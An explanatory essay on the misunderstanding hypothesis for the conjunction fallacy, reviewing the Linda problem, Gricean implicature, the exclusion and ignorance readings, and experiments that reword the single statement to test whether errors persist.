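# The misunderstanding hypothesis for the conjunction fallacy and the experiments that test it

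## What is the conjunction fallacy, and what would it mean to have misunderstood the question?

The conjunction fallacy is the error of thinking it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave the error its name and its best-known demonstration, a short problem about a woman called Linda. Most people appear to get it wrong. Critics have since argued that many of these people make no mistake about probability, because they take the question to mean something the experimenters did not intend. This view is called the misunderstanding hypothesis. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, rank it as the most important of the explanations that followed Tversky and Kahneman's own. They also note that 4,080 articles had cited the 1983 paper by 2016, and that 272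 of these reported experiments on probability estimates.

### The Linda problem

Participants read a sketch of an invented person named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then say which is more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" (the single statement, or A) or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" (the conjunction, or A-and-B, where B is the added statement about feminism).

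Tversky and Kahneman gave this choice to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and 85% of them picked the conjunction. Half the students saw the statements in the opposite order, which made no difference.

In the main study, the two statements appeared in a list of eight, among fillers such as "Linda is a psychiatric social worker", and participants ranked all eight from most to least probable. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained participants to notice that "bank teller" appeared twice and to rank the conjunction lower. Instead, 89% of the undergraduates without statistical training ranked it higher than "bank teller" alone, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The version with only the two statements was an attempt to make the comparison impossible to overlook.

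The 85% figure is at the high end of what later researchers have found, though the rate varies widely and is rarely negligible. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the same two statements to 86 students in California, and 50 of them (58%) chose the conjunction. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, used similar character sketches with three samples of psychology undergraduates from one university. The share who rated a conjunction above one of its parts was between 22% and 34% in one sample and between 67% and 74% in another, and Marshall and Meins could not explain the difference.

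### The conjunction rule

The rule that these answers seem to break is that A-and-B can never be more probable than A alone. The proof takes two lines:

1. Whenever A is true, either B is true as well or it is not, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
2. P(A and not B) cannot be less than zero, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Counting people makes the same point. Imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description, and suppose that five of them work as bank tellers and four of those five are active feminists. The four feminist bank tellers are among the five bank tellers. If feminism were more common in the group, the four might become five, but they could never become six. Marshall and Meins use playing cards: a red queen is a less likely draw than a red card or a queen. (A standard pack has 26 red cards and four queens, but only two red queens.)

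Tversky and Kahneman had a good reason to test people on the conjunction rule in particular. People who know and believe different things can reasonably give different probabilities that Linda is a bank teller, so no single figure is correct, but an experimenter can check whether one person's judgements are consistent with each other. The rule holds whatever probabilities the person starts from and whether or not A and B are independent. It also holds in several non-standard theories of belief, such as possibility theory, so rejecting standard probability theory does little to justify a participant's violation of the rule. Defenders of the misunderstanding hypothesis can accept all of this, but they dispute whether the rule applies to the comparison that participants actually make.

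### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well an outcome matches their mental picture of the person or process behind it. Linda fits the picture of an active feminist but not that of a bank teller, so adding feminism to the bank teller improves the fit. Extra detail can therefore increase resemblance, but it can never increase probability. To test this explanation, they asked 88 undergraduates to rank the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Of these students, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", which is not a mistake when the question is about resemblance. The average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost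 everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

This is strong evidence that the sketch drives the answers, but it is weaker evidence against a misreading than it seems, because a misreading could produce the same pattern without any error of reasoning. Suppose a participant takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Given the sketch, she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one. Without the sketch, most people would guess that few bank tellers are active feminists, so the same participant would rank the conjunction lower.

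Marshall and Meins recently tested representativeness in a setting with less room for interpretation. A single player wins by drawing a blue poker chip from a bag, while a team of two wins only if both members draw blue. In one condition, the single player and one team member each had a poor chance and the other team member had a good one. The team could not be more likely to win than the single player, yet between 55% and 72% of adults, depending on the sample, chose the team. Fewer did so when all three players had the same poor chance. This fits the idea that one attractive component makes the whole seem more likely. Other results fit representativeness less well. Asking adults to think aloud, which should weaken a quick judgement by resemblance, reduced their errors about people but not about chips, and the two kinds of error correlated only weakly, at about 0.2.

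### Implicature

Even a careful reader can misread the Linda problem, because listeners in ordinary conversation constantly, and usually correctly, take speakers to mean more than their words state. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how they infer this extra meaning.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has literally said only where a garage is, but the driver gathers that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the reply would be useless. Grice called what a speaker suggests in this way, without stating it, an implicature.

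Listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that a speaker is cooperating with them. Grice divided this assumption into maxims, two of which matter most here. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and it explains the garage example. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and, Grice added with some hesitation, no more. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France and one asks where a mutual friend lives, hoping to visit. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too vague for planning a route. A cooperative speaker would most likely answer this way because he does not know the town, so that is what the listener concludes.

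A speaker can withdraw an implicature, unlike the literal meaning of a sentence, without contradicting himself. Grice called this cancelling the implicature. For example, the passer-by could add that the garage is closed today. He would be less helpful than he had seemed, but his original statement could still be true even though what he suggested was false.

A participant in an experiment is in a kind of conversation with the experimenter, who presumably chose the words for a reason. When "Linda is a bank teller" appears beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", the participant may reasonably take the shorter sentence to mean that Linda is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman thought of this possibility as soon as they saw how many students had chosen the conjunction. The idea is testable because, if the reading is an implicature, an experimenter should be able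 to cancel it by adding or changing a few words.

### Two hypotheses and four possible misreadings

The reasoning-bias hypothesis is that most people understand the task as the experimenter intended and still reason wrongly about it. Representativeness is one account of how they go wrong, though the hypothesis does not depend on it. The misunderstanding hypothesis is that most of the apparent errors come from misreading the options, the question or the task. The term "conjunction fallacy" is best kept for cases where a person understood both statements as intended and still judged A-and-B more probable than A. The 85% figure is therefore the rate at which people gave that answer, and the two sides disagree about how many of those answers were fallacies.

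There are four places where a misreading could enter.

| Part of the task | Intended meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The single statement | Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist | Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist |
| The word "and" | Both things are true of Linda | At least one of them is, as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues |
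| The word "probable" | Having the higher mathematical probability | Plausible, or well supported by the evidence |
| The goal of the task | To compare the chances that two statements are true | To say what the sketch suggests about Linda |

Each misreading excuses the answer in a different way. If A excludes feminists, it does not cover feminist bank tellers, so either statement could be more probable. The economist Colin Camerer, quoted by Charness and colleagues, concluded that no ranking of the statements is wrong under this reading. If "and" covers everyone who is a bank teller or a feminist, the longer statement includes all the bank tellers and other people too, so choosing it is correct. A participant who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" can see that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but plausibility, unlike probability, can increase as a story gains detail. Someone who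 mistakes the goal may understand every word but consider the conjunction rule irrelevant. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, after accepting that the rule was valid, explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Suppose an experimenter rewords the problem to rule out one of these misreadings. If that misreading caused most of the errors, most of them should disappear. Under the reasoning-bias hypothesis, the error rate should stay high, because Linda still sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller. The two hypotheses also lead to different predictions about individuals. If misreading is the cause, the people who choose the conjunction should mostly be those who misread the question, and those who read it correctly should mostly choose A.

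In practice, neither outcome is fully decisive. If errors persist, a defender of the misunderstanding hypothesis can reply that participants still misread the reworded question, or that the rewording removed only one of the four misreadings. If errors fall, a supporter of the reasoning-bias hypothesis can reply that the new wording may also have made it clearer that one group lies inside the other, and so helped people avoid a real error of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave this explanation for their finding that participants made far fewer errors when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each of two groups than when asked for percentages. A persuasive experiment therefore has to remove a misreading without giving away the answer, or find out directly how each participant understood the words.

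Tversky and Kahneman proposed a different test, based on how people react after hearing an explanation of the problem. They count an answer as a fallacy if most of those who gave it then accept that they made a real error, that the error was about concepts and not just words, and that they should have known better. People who had merely misunderstood would protest that they knew the right answer all along. Few participants protested in discussions after the experiments, so Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the errors were genuine. This evidence is useful but fairly weak, because the interviews were informal and a student who has just heard an explanation from the experimenter may find it easier to concede than to argue about what "bank teller" meant. The participant who thought the question was about opinions did not defend the answer either, but the remark sounds very much like a report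 of a misunderstanding.

Tversky and Kahneman also admitted that it can be hard to tell a fallacy from a misunderstanding. In an earlier study, most of their participants had judged a description more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. Physical education teachers are teachers, so this breaks the same rule. But people might well use "teacher" in a sense that excludes physical education teachers, just as they often use "animal" in a sense that excludes insects. Tversky and Kahneman could not tell which explanation was right, so in the 1983 studies they used clearly defined classes, such as bank tellers and feminists, to avoid the problem.

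### Why the dispute matters for human rationality

The conjunction rule is one of the simplest laws of probability, and more demanding principles presuppose it, including Bayesian updating (revising a probability given new evidence) and the maximisation of expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman argued from the Linda problem and others like it that people who break the simple rule can hardly be expected to follow the harder ones, so theories that assume coherent beliefs describe real people badly. Charness and colleagues, writing as economists, also treat the rule as a basic tenet of any theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

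This conclusion follows from the answers only if participants were comparing the probabilities of the two statements the experimenter had in mind. A participant who thinks the choice is between a feminist bank teller and a non-feminist one, and who picks the feminist, has used the sketch sensibly and broken no rule of probability. From that answer, the experimenter learns something about how people interpret sentences but nothing about whether they can reason with probabilities. The interpretation isn't a sign of poor thinking either, since the driver uses the same kind of inference to get to the garage.

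Tversky and Kahneman warned against explaining errors away with charitable interpretations that the participants themselves would not endorse. For any wrong answer, an ingenious critic can find some question that it would have answered correctly. If that were enough to defend the answer, no experiment could ever show that anyone had reasoned badly. The misunderstanding hypothesis therefore needs evidence that people read the problem in one of these other ways, and often enough to account for the errors.

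## Why might people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", and what would follow?

Most work on misreading concerns the single statement, "Linda is a bank teller". Under the exclusion reading, participants take it to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not active in the feminist movement ("A and not B"). The philosopher Jonathan Adler suggested in 1984 that the habits of ordinary conversation could lead people to this reading. In 1991, the psychologists Guy Politzer and Ira Noveck developed the idea, as did the psychologists Dulany and Hilton in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*.

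### How people might reach the exclusion reading

The words "Linda is a bank teller" do not rule out feminism, so anyone who understands them that way must have inferred it. Politzer, in *Reasoning, Judgment, and Pragmatics*, argues that participants treat the problem as a message from the experimenter and assume that everything in it is there for a reason. The inference then has four steps:

1. The sketch must matter. Logically it doesn't, since the conjunction rule settles the answer whatever Linda is like. But people do not expect an experimenter to describe someone in detail for nothing.
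2. What it matters to is feminism. Linda's student politics are good evidence about whether she is a feminist and poor evidence about where she works. Participants therefore take the problem as a test of how well they can judge people, with Linda's feminism as the point at issue.
3. The longer statement says that she is a feminist. Apart from that, it matches the shorter one.
4. The shorter statement must therefore say that she is not. If it left the matter open, the experimenter would be asking people to compare a group with a part of the same group, which is an odd request.

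The first two steps rest on Grice's maxim of relation and the last two mainly on his maxim of quantity. A waiter who asks "Coffee, or coffee with milk?" relies on a similar inference. A customer who answers "Coffee" expects it black, although coffee with milk is also coffee.

Politzer describes an experiment that gives some direct evidence that naming part of a group can change what the name of the whole group means. Children aged six and seven looked at a picture of five daisies and three tulips. When the experimenter asked them to point to the flowers first, 90% pointed to all eight. When they had to point to the daisies first, half then pointed only to the tulips when asked for the flowers. This helps explain why young children, asked whether there are more daisies or more flowers, tend to answer "daisies". When five-year-olds pointed to the flowers and then the daisies before answering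 a reworded question that also mentioned tulips, half answered correctly, compared with 6% on the standard question.

Politzer and Noveck looked for the same effect in a problem closer to Linda's. Their participants read about Daniel, a brilliant and determined student. One group compared "Daniel entered Medical School" with statements that he dropped out for lack of interest and that he graduated, both of which require him to have entered. A second group saw the same possibilities with the shared part spelled out, as in "Daniel entered Medical School and graduated". The error rate was 31% in the first group and 53% in the second, compared with 77% on a problem like Linda's. Spelling out the shared part led to more errors, as Politzer and Noveck had predicted, because repeating "entered Medical School" makes readers more likely to contrast entering and graduating with only entering. If people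 erred because they overlooked that one statement includes the other, spelling out the overlap should have reduced errors.

The result supports the inference, but it does not show that the remaining 31% reasoned badly. Even in the first version, a reader could take "entered" to mean that Daniel enrolled and got no further. The gap between 53% and 77% is also hard to interpret, because the two problems differ in both content and wording.

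If the second step is right, people should make more conjunction errors when B matters more to the conversation, because listeners draw conclusions from an omission only if the missing information would have been relevant. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, ran two experiments that made B more relevant without changing its probability or how strongly the evidence supported it, and errors became more common. The exclusion reading would explain this, but so would other accounts in which relevance affects the answer directly.

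### Leaving something out and denying it

Someone who says only that Linda is a bank teller has not asserted that she is a feminist. A listener must make a further inference to conclude that the speaker thinks she isn't one. Similarly, in Grice's South of France example, the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in, not that the friend lives in no particular town.

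Linguists call the inference that the speaker does not believe the stronger claim a primary implicature, and the inference that the speaker believes it is false a secondary implicature. Mascarenhas (2016) applies these terms to the Linda problem in *The role of linguistic interpretation in human failures of reasoning*. The exclusion reading is a secondary implicature, so the listener has to assume that the speaker knows the facts.

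Politzer tested how much this assumption matters. Participants read about a radar operator who reports that some of the spots on her screen are large. About 75% took her to mean that some but not all were large when they believed she was certain of what she saw, compared with about 50% when they believed she was rushed and unsure. This suggests that people consider what a speaker knows, although about half still inferred "not all" when they had little reason to.

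In the Linda problem, the experimenter made Linda up and could presumably settle any question about her, but doesn't assert that she is a bank teller. Participants have to compare that statement with another possibility, so the usual reasoning about why a speaker didn't say more doesn't quite fit. The waiter example suggests a better explanation. A customer offered coffee or coffee with milk expects the two options to be different, and so takes "coffee" to mean "coffee without milk" without assuming anything about what the waiter knows.

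If people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" because the options contrast, they should do so most often when they see only those two statements. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people judged the conjunction more probable about as often with a list of eight statements as with only two. This is a problem for the account, though not a severe one. Seeing only the two statements may also help some people notice that one includes the other, which could cancel out the effect of the stronger contrast. The longer list also included "Linda is active in the feminist movement", which gave readers another statement to contrast with "bank teller".

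### When the exclusion reading excuses the answer

The effect of the exclusion reading is easy to express as a model. All the probabilities here take the sketch of Linda as given. A participant with the exclusion reading judges "Linda is a bank teller" by P(A and not B) instead of P(A), and is right to prefer the conjunction if

P(A and B) > P(A and not B).

Each side is P(A) multiplied by a conditional probability, so this is the same as

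P(A) × P(B given A) > P(A) × (1 − P(B given A)).

As long as P(A) is above zero, it cancels, leaving P(B given A) > 1/2. Preferring the conjunction is correct only if Linda is more likely than not to be an active feminist if she is a bank teller. How likely she is to be a bank teller makes no difference.

Suppose that P(A) is 0.05. The table gives the result for two different beliefs about feminism among bank tellers who fit the sketch.

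| | P(B given A) = 0.6 | P(B given A) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller", as intended | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Bank teller", under the exclusion reading | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| "Bank teller and feminist" | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Correct answer under the exclusion reading | The conjunction | The single statement |

The second column is the basis of an objection. Many people who went on marches as students later took ordinary jobs and gave up politics, so most bank tellers with Linda's past are probably not active in the feminist movement. If so, anyone who chose the conjunction was wrong even under the exclusion reading.

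Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Mascarenhas thinks that the exclusion reading excuses the answer only in part, because the participant would still need something like base-rate neglect, meaning too little attention to how common a trait is in general. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, a chapter by the psychologist Katya Tentori, takes the opposite view. Tentori assumes that in typical problems of this type "A and B" really is more probable than "A and not B", so that the misreading would fully excuse the answer. (She doubts on other grounds that it is the main cause of the errors.)

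The defence depends on what participants believe, and *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* (Lu, 2015) provides some evidence. Lu asked 104 Chinese students for numerical estimates about Linda. On average, they gave a 78% chance that she was a feminist and a 13% chance that she was a bank teller. If the two traits were independent, the chance that she was a feminist if she was a bank teller would also be 78%, which is above one half. Lu reports that Politzer and Noveck's argument assumed independence and a probability of feminism above 0.5. But independence is doubtful, because the problem pairs a trait that suits Linda with a job that does not. Learning that she had become a bank teller might well make people less sure that she is a feminist. To settle the matter, we would need participants' estimates of the probability that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller, which Lu did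 not ask for.

Participants who overestimate this probability may be making a different mistake from breaking the conjunction rule, though it may have a similar cause. In another well-known problem, participants learn that a panel has described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, read one description that sounds like an engineer, and say how likely it is that the person is one. Most rely on the description and ignore the proportions. When Politzer and Laura Macchi replaced the description with a bare statement that it was typical of an engineer, 85% of participants gave the proportion of engineers, compared with 17% in a control group. This suggests that people neglect base rates partly because they assume that a detailed description must be what the question is about. The same assumption is the first step towards the exclusion reading.

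The objection also has less force outside the Linda problem. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the two statements are that a man called Mr F. has had one or more heart attacks, and that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55. Plausibly, most men who have had a heart attack are over 55, so someone who reads the shorter statement as "has had one or more heart attacks and is 55 or younger" can judge the longer one more probable without any dubious belief about who has heart attacks.

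### Conjunctions that beat both parts

People sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts, which breaks the conjunction rule twice. Misreading only A as "A and not B" can't explain this, because a participant who understands B as intended should still rate it at least as probable as "A and B".

The model can explain why participants rate a conjunction above both of its parts if they read each part exclusively, so that A means "A and not B" and B means "B and not A". Under this reading, the conjunction is more probable than either part when P(B given A) and P(A given B) are each more than one half. The next table shows the results for two independent statements, with "unlikely" as 0.2 and "likely" as 0.7.

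| Parts | A and not B | B and not A | A and B | Predicted position of the conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Below both parts |
| A unlikely, B likely | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 | Between the parts |
| Both likely | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 | Above both parts |

According to Asudeh's *A Satisficing Account of Conjunction Fallacies* (2020), Yates and Carlson reported these three patterns in 1986. The middle row is the standard Linda result, with "feminist" ranked first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last.

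Later data fit the model much less well. Lu collected estimates from 224 students, including the 104 already mentioned, for several pairs of statements about Linda. When one statement was likely and the other unlikely, nearly 70% of responses gave the conjunction an estimate between those of its parts, as the model predicts. For two likely statements, though, Asudeh reads Lu's results as showing no error in just over 40% of responses and a double error in slightly under 30%, and the figures for two unlikely statements were almost the same. Under the exclusion reading, these two types of pair should differ sharply.

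Two unlikely statements can produce a double error under the model, but only if they tend to be true together. Veloz and Sobetska give an example from romantic fiction, in which two strangers' trains both fail and they fall in love while waiting. They imagine someone who gives each event a probability of 0.1 and the combination 0.5, which they regard as extremely irrational. But the numbers are consistent if each part is read as excluding the other, because they then describe three mutually exclusive outcomes with a total probability of 0.7. Such ratings are very rare in print. Of the 416 sets of average ratings that Veloz and Sobetska collected, only two had a conjunction above 0.5 when neither part was.

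Lu's averages also allow a more direct check of how participants read the statements. Under the exclusion reading, "A" and "A and B" can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. One group of 41 students gave an average of 72% to "Linda is an avid reader" and 67% to "Linda is an avid reader and is active in the feminist movement". These add up to 139%, so at least some of the students either did not use the exclusion reading or gave probabilities that are impossible under it. For "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", the averages in the largest group were 13% and 30%. Their total is below 100%, but under the exclusion reading it would mean Linda has a 43% chance of being a bank teller, feminist or not, which is surprisingly high for a job that seems not to suit her. However, Lu's participants were estimating probabilities for a whole list of statements, and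 people choosing between just two may read them differently.

### Formal rivals to the exclusion reading

Lu's "equate-to-differentiate" model explains the Linda result in a way that looks similar but involves no misreading. In this model, people simplify a comparison by ignoring whatever the options share. "Bank teller" appears in both statements, so they cancel it, which leaves "feminist" in the conjunction and nothing in the shorter statement. "Bank teller" then stands in for the shorter statement, and people compare the probability that Linda is a feminist with the probability that she is a bank teller. Lu calls this a pragmatic heuristic, but it is a shortcut in judgement rather than an inference about what a speaker meant.

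Lu's model implies that people prefer the conjunction to A whenever B seems more likely than A, a much weaker condition than P(B given A) > 1/2. If P(A) is 0.05 and P(B) is 0.3, people who cancel the shared part will choose the conjunction, while people with the exclusion reading should choose the single statement if the two traits are independent. The many errors on pairs of unlikely statements therefore count against the exclusion reading and are easier to explain with Lu's model. But Lu's model has trouble explaining double errors, because it always places the conjunction between its parts. About 17% of responses in Lu's second experiment contained a double error.

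Lu applies the same rule to statements joined by "or". In a separate experiment, about half of 41 students rated "Linda will be a bank teller or will be active in the feminist movement" as less likely than one of its parts. This is also impossible if "or" includes the case where both parts are true. Reading each part as excluding the other would make the answer even more wrong, because it makes the parts less probable. But people often take "or" to mean "one or the other but not both". On that reading, the "or" statement is less probable than "feminist" whenever Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller and not a feminist, which is the 1/2 condition again. Misreading can therefore explain both errors, but only if people read "feminist" as intended and "or" exclusively.

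Asudeh and Gianluca Giorgolo, both linguists, at first gave implicature a smaller role. In their 2014 model, people with nothing at stake judge likelihood on five rough levels, from impossible to certain, instead of calculating with numbers. They give a conjunction the level of its less likely part, so "feminist bank teller" ties with "bank teller" as unlikely. People then break the tie by the maxim of relation, favoring "feminist bank teller" because feminism is connected with the sketch and bank telling isn't. A slight conversational preference would be enough to produce the result, whatever share of bank tellers are feminists. Asudeh and Giorgolo later dropped this explanation because they could find no systematic way to define relevance. They adopted a different method of combining likelihoods, which places the conjunction's likelihood between those of its parts without appealing to conversation.

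### Misreading and error in the same crowd

The dispute can sound like a choice between a population that misreads and a population that reasons badly, but both could be true of many people at once. Let m be the share of participants who misread the problem and choose the conjunction as a result. Let e be the error rate among everyone else. Then

observed rate = m + (1 − m) × e.

When Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement, 57% of participants still favoured the conjunction. If this wording removes every misreading and has no other effect, then e, the error rate among people who understand the question, is 0.57. The original 85% then gives m, the share who misread it, as (0.85 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.65. Of 100 people given the original problem, about 65 would misread it, and 20 of the other 35 would make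 a real error. Misreading would therefore account for most of the original answers favouring the conjunction, but most people would still get the question wrong once they understood it.

These figures are only illustrative, because the 85% comes from a task in which participants chose between the statements and the 57% comes from one that asked for a different form of answer. Mascarenhas also notes that the rate fell to 56% when participants saw the original wording but were asked which statement they would bet on, so a fall of this size can occur without any attempt to correct the exclusion reading. If the new wording also helps people reason, by making it clearer that one statement includes the other, then e, the error rate among people who understood the original wording, must have been higher than 57%. If e was 0.75, for example, m drops to 0.40.

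The calculation also assumes that people who misread the original would, once they understood it, go wrong at the same rate as everyone else. Without that assumption, the two percentages give only a range for m. The fall of 28 points is the share of people who misread the original and then answer correctly after the change, so m must be at least 0.28. It could be as high as 0.85 if everyone who read the original properly also answered it correctly. Group percentages cannot narrow this range, so researchers need to know how each person understood the words.

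Dulany and Hilton tested this with four of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. They either asked participants how they had interpreted the single statement or added information to steer them towards one interpretation. They counted an answer as a fallacy only if the person had taken the single statement to cover every case in which it is true. By this standard, they put the fallacy rate at between 0% and 38%, a range that includes the 20% in the calculation above.

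A weakness of their method is that people who report an interpretation after answering may be looking for one that makes sense of their choice. Reports of excusing interpretations were most common on the problems where most people chose the conjunction, but this could be because the interpretations led to the choices or because people found them afterwards to justify the choices. Dulany and Hilton think that representativeness and conversation work together rather than compete as explanations, with Linda's resemblance to a feminist and conversational assumptions jointly shaping what people take "bank teller" to mean.

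### Hearing "I can't tell whether she is a feminist"

In Dulany and Hilton's second experiment, the most common excusing interpretation was that the evidence was insufficient for saying more, rather than that Linda is not a feminist. Mascarenhas uses a similar idea in his alternative to the exclusion reading, which he first set out in his 2014 dissertation. He proposes that people take the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and that the speaker can't tell whether she is a feminist. In an abstract for his talk *Interpreting the conjunction fallacy*, he concludes that the supposed fallacy "is no fallacy at all".

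This ignorance reading is a primary implicature, so it does not depend on treating an omission as a denial. It is also much harder to cancel than the reading that Linda is not a feminist, which a speaker can easily correct by saying "Linda is a bank teller, and in fact a feminist too." Tversky and Kahneman chose the phrase "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to prevent the "not a feminist" reading. The phrase does make that reading implausible, but according to Mascarenhas it expresses ignorance outright. As support, Mascarenhas notes that it sounds strange to say that Linda is a feminist bank teller whether or not she is a feminist. That is suggestive, but the sentence might sound strange simply because its second half is pointless after its first.

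His explanation has three premises:

1. People take the shorter statement to imply ignorance about B.
2. They think that B is more likely than not, with the help of some base-rate neglect.
3. They therefore mark the shorter statement down, because it claims ignorance about something on which they do not feel ignorant.

Ordinary assertions give the first premise good support. Degano, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *The ups and downs of ignorance*, give the example of a speaker who says that a mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. Listeners typically conclude that the speaker doesn't know which. But they may not if they know the speaker is withholding information. A quiz-show host who says that the prize is behind the red door or the blue door does not seem unsure where it is. Politzer points out that participants see experimenters similarly, as people who already know how to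 find the answer and want to see whether others can. The premise is more plausible if it is about what anyone who has read the sketch doesn't know, rather than what the experimenter doesn't know. This is also closer to what Dulany and Hilton's participants reported.

The second premise fits the estimates Lu collected, in which the average probability that Linda was a feminist was between 67% and 78% across three groups. But this premise seems too weak to support the third, because a person who thinks there is a 60% chance that Linda is a feminist should agree that they can't tell whether she is one.

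To extend the earlier model, let q be the probability that a participant gives to the claim of ignorance, and suppose q doesn't depend on Linda's job. The shorter statement gets P(A) × q, and the conjunction gets P(A) × P(B given A), so the participant should prefer the conjunction only if P(B given A) is greater than q. Someone who puts P(B given A) at 0.6 and accepts that the matter is open will have a q close to 1, and so should choose the shorter statement. For the explanation to work, many participants must feel practically certain that Linda is a feminist. An average of 78% suggests that some do, but many others could still have considerable doubt.

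Mascarenhas himself asks whether such people would be reasoning badly. Someone who rejects "I can't tell whether she is a feminist" because they feel sure that she is one has not broken the conjunction rule, but they may still be far too confident about a stranger after reading a few sentences about her. In later work, described in a talk announcement by CFCUL (2021), a centre for the philosophy of science in Lisbon, he relies less on implicature and more on the idea that people are answering a question about evidence.

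Researchers could separate the exclusion and ignorance readings by changing who is speaking, as Politzer did with the radar operator. If participants learned that the statements came from a close friend of Linda's, they would have less reason to think the shorter one meant the speaker didn't know whether she was a feminist, and more reason to think it meant she wasn't. If a computer had put the statements together at random, they would have little reason to infer either. Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues made a similar change in a different reasoning task, in which people try to discover a rule for number sequences from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule is that the numbers increase, but many people propose something more specific, such as even numbers. When the researchers presented the example as the random output of a computer program, wrong first answers fell by half.

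## Do people still choose the conjunction when the shorter statement is reworded?

If people choose the conjunction because "Linda is a bank teller" suggests that she isn't a feminist, rewording the sentence to remove that suggestion should change their answers. Researchers have tried several rewordings, and these usually reduce errors, but in three of the five best-known versions more than half of participants still favoured the conjunction. The reductions are also hard to interpret, because a clearer sentence may make the problem easier as well as removing the suggestion.

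### Tversky and Kahneman's two attempts

Tversky and Kahneman first changed the task but kept the statements the same. They thought that comparing two statements when one includes the other might seem so trivial that participants would read a contrast into them. A rating task should give people no reason to do this, because it makes sense to rate the probability of each statement even if one includes the other. A new group of 119 students rated both statements on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 9 ("extremely likely"). The average rating was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for the conjunction. The conjunction was rated higher by 82% of the students, close to the 85% of earlier participants who had picked it when they had to choose.

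So the effect does not depend on making people choose. The result is weaker evidence about how they read the statements, because each student still saw both together. Similarly, a customer asked to rate "coffee" and "coffee with milk" would probably still take "coffee" to mean black coffee.

Tversky and Kahneman then added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement and asked 75 students to rate it and the conjunction on the same scale. The reworded statement averaged 3.8 and the conjunction averaged 5.1. 57% of the students rated the conjunction higher, and only 16% rated it lower. The other 27% must have rated the two equally, which the conjunction rule allows.

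The 57% should be compared with the 82% from the same rating scale, not the 85% from the choice. The fall is then 25 points, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points. Using 82% also lowers the earlier estimate of how many participants misread the original statement, from 65% to 58%.

### Later rewordings

Messer and Griggs made a similar comparison in *Another Look at Linda* (1993). They found that 77% of participants favoured the conjunction with the original wording, compared with 56% when the wording explicitly left open whether Linda was a feminist. By the same calculation, about 48% had misread the original.

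Agnoli and Krantz (1989), in *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda "may or may not" be a feminist, and 69% of participants still made the conjunction error. They were mainly studying whether teaching people other strategies stops them from relying on rules of thumb such as representativeness.

Dulany and Hilton were more explicit, telling participants that the shorter statement covered "two logical possibilities", one in which Linda is a feminist and one in which she isn't. The rate of choosing the conjunction was 38%, which is also the top of the range they give for genuine fallacies.

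The lowest rate comes from Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990), *More about linda or conjunctions in context*, where about 20% of participants made the error when the problem was set ten years ahead.

| Study | Change | Share still favouring the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and Krantz | Linda "may or may not" be a feminist | 69% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
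| Messer and Griggs | The shorter statement explicitly leaves feminism open | 56% |
| Dulany and Hilton | The shorter statement covers "two logical possibilities" | 38% |
| Macdonald and Gilhooly | The problem looks ten years ahead | About 20% |

These rates come from different participants and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to which change works best. "Whether or not" and "may or may not" mean almost the same thing, but their rates differ by 12 points.

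The two lowest rates come from the versions that changed the most. The phrase "two logical possibilities" corrects the exclusion reading, but the word "logical" could also lead someone who had thought the experimenter wanted an opinion about Linda to realise that the question has a right answer. The fall to 38% could therefore have happened because the new wording corrected two misreadings, because it encouraged more careful reasoning, or both.

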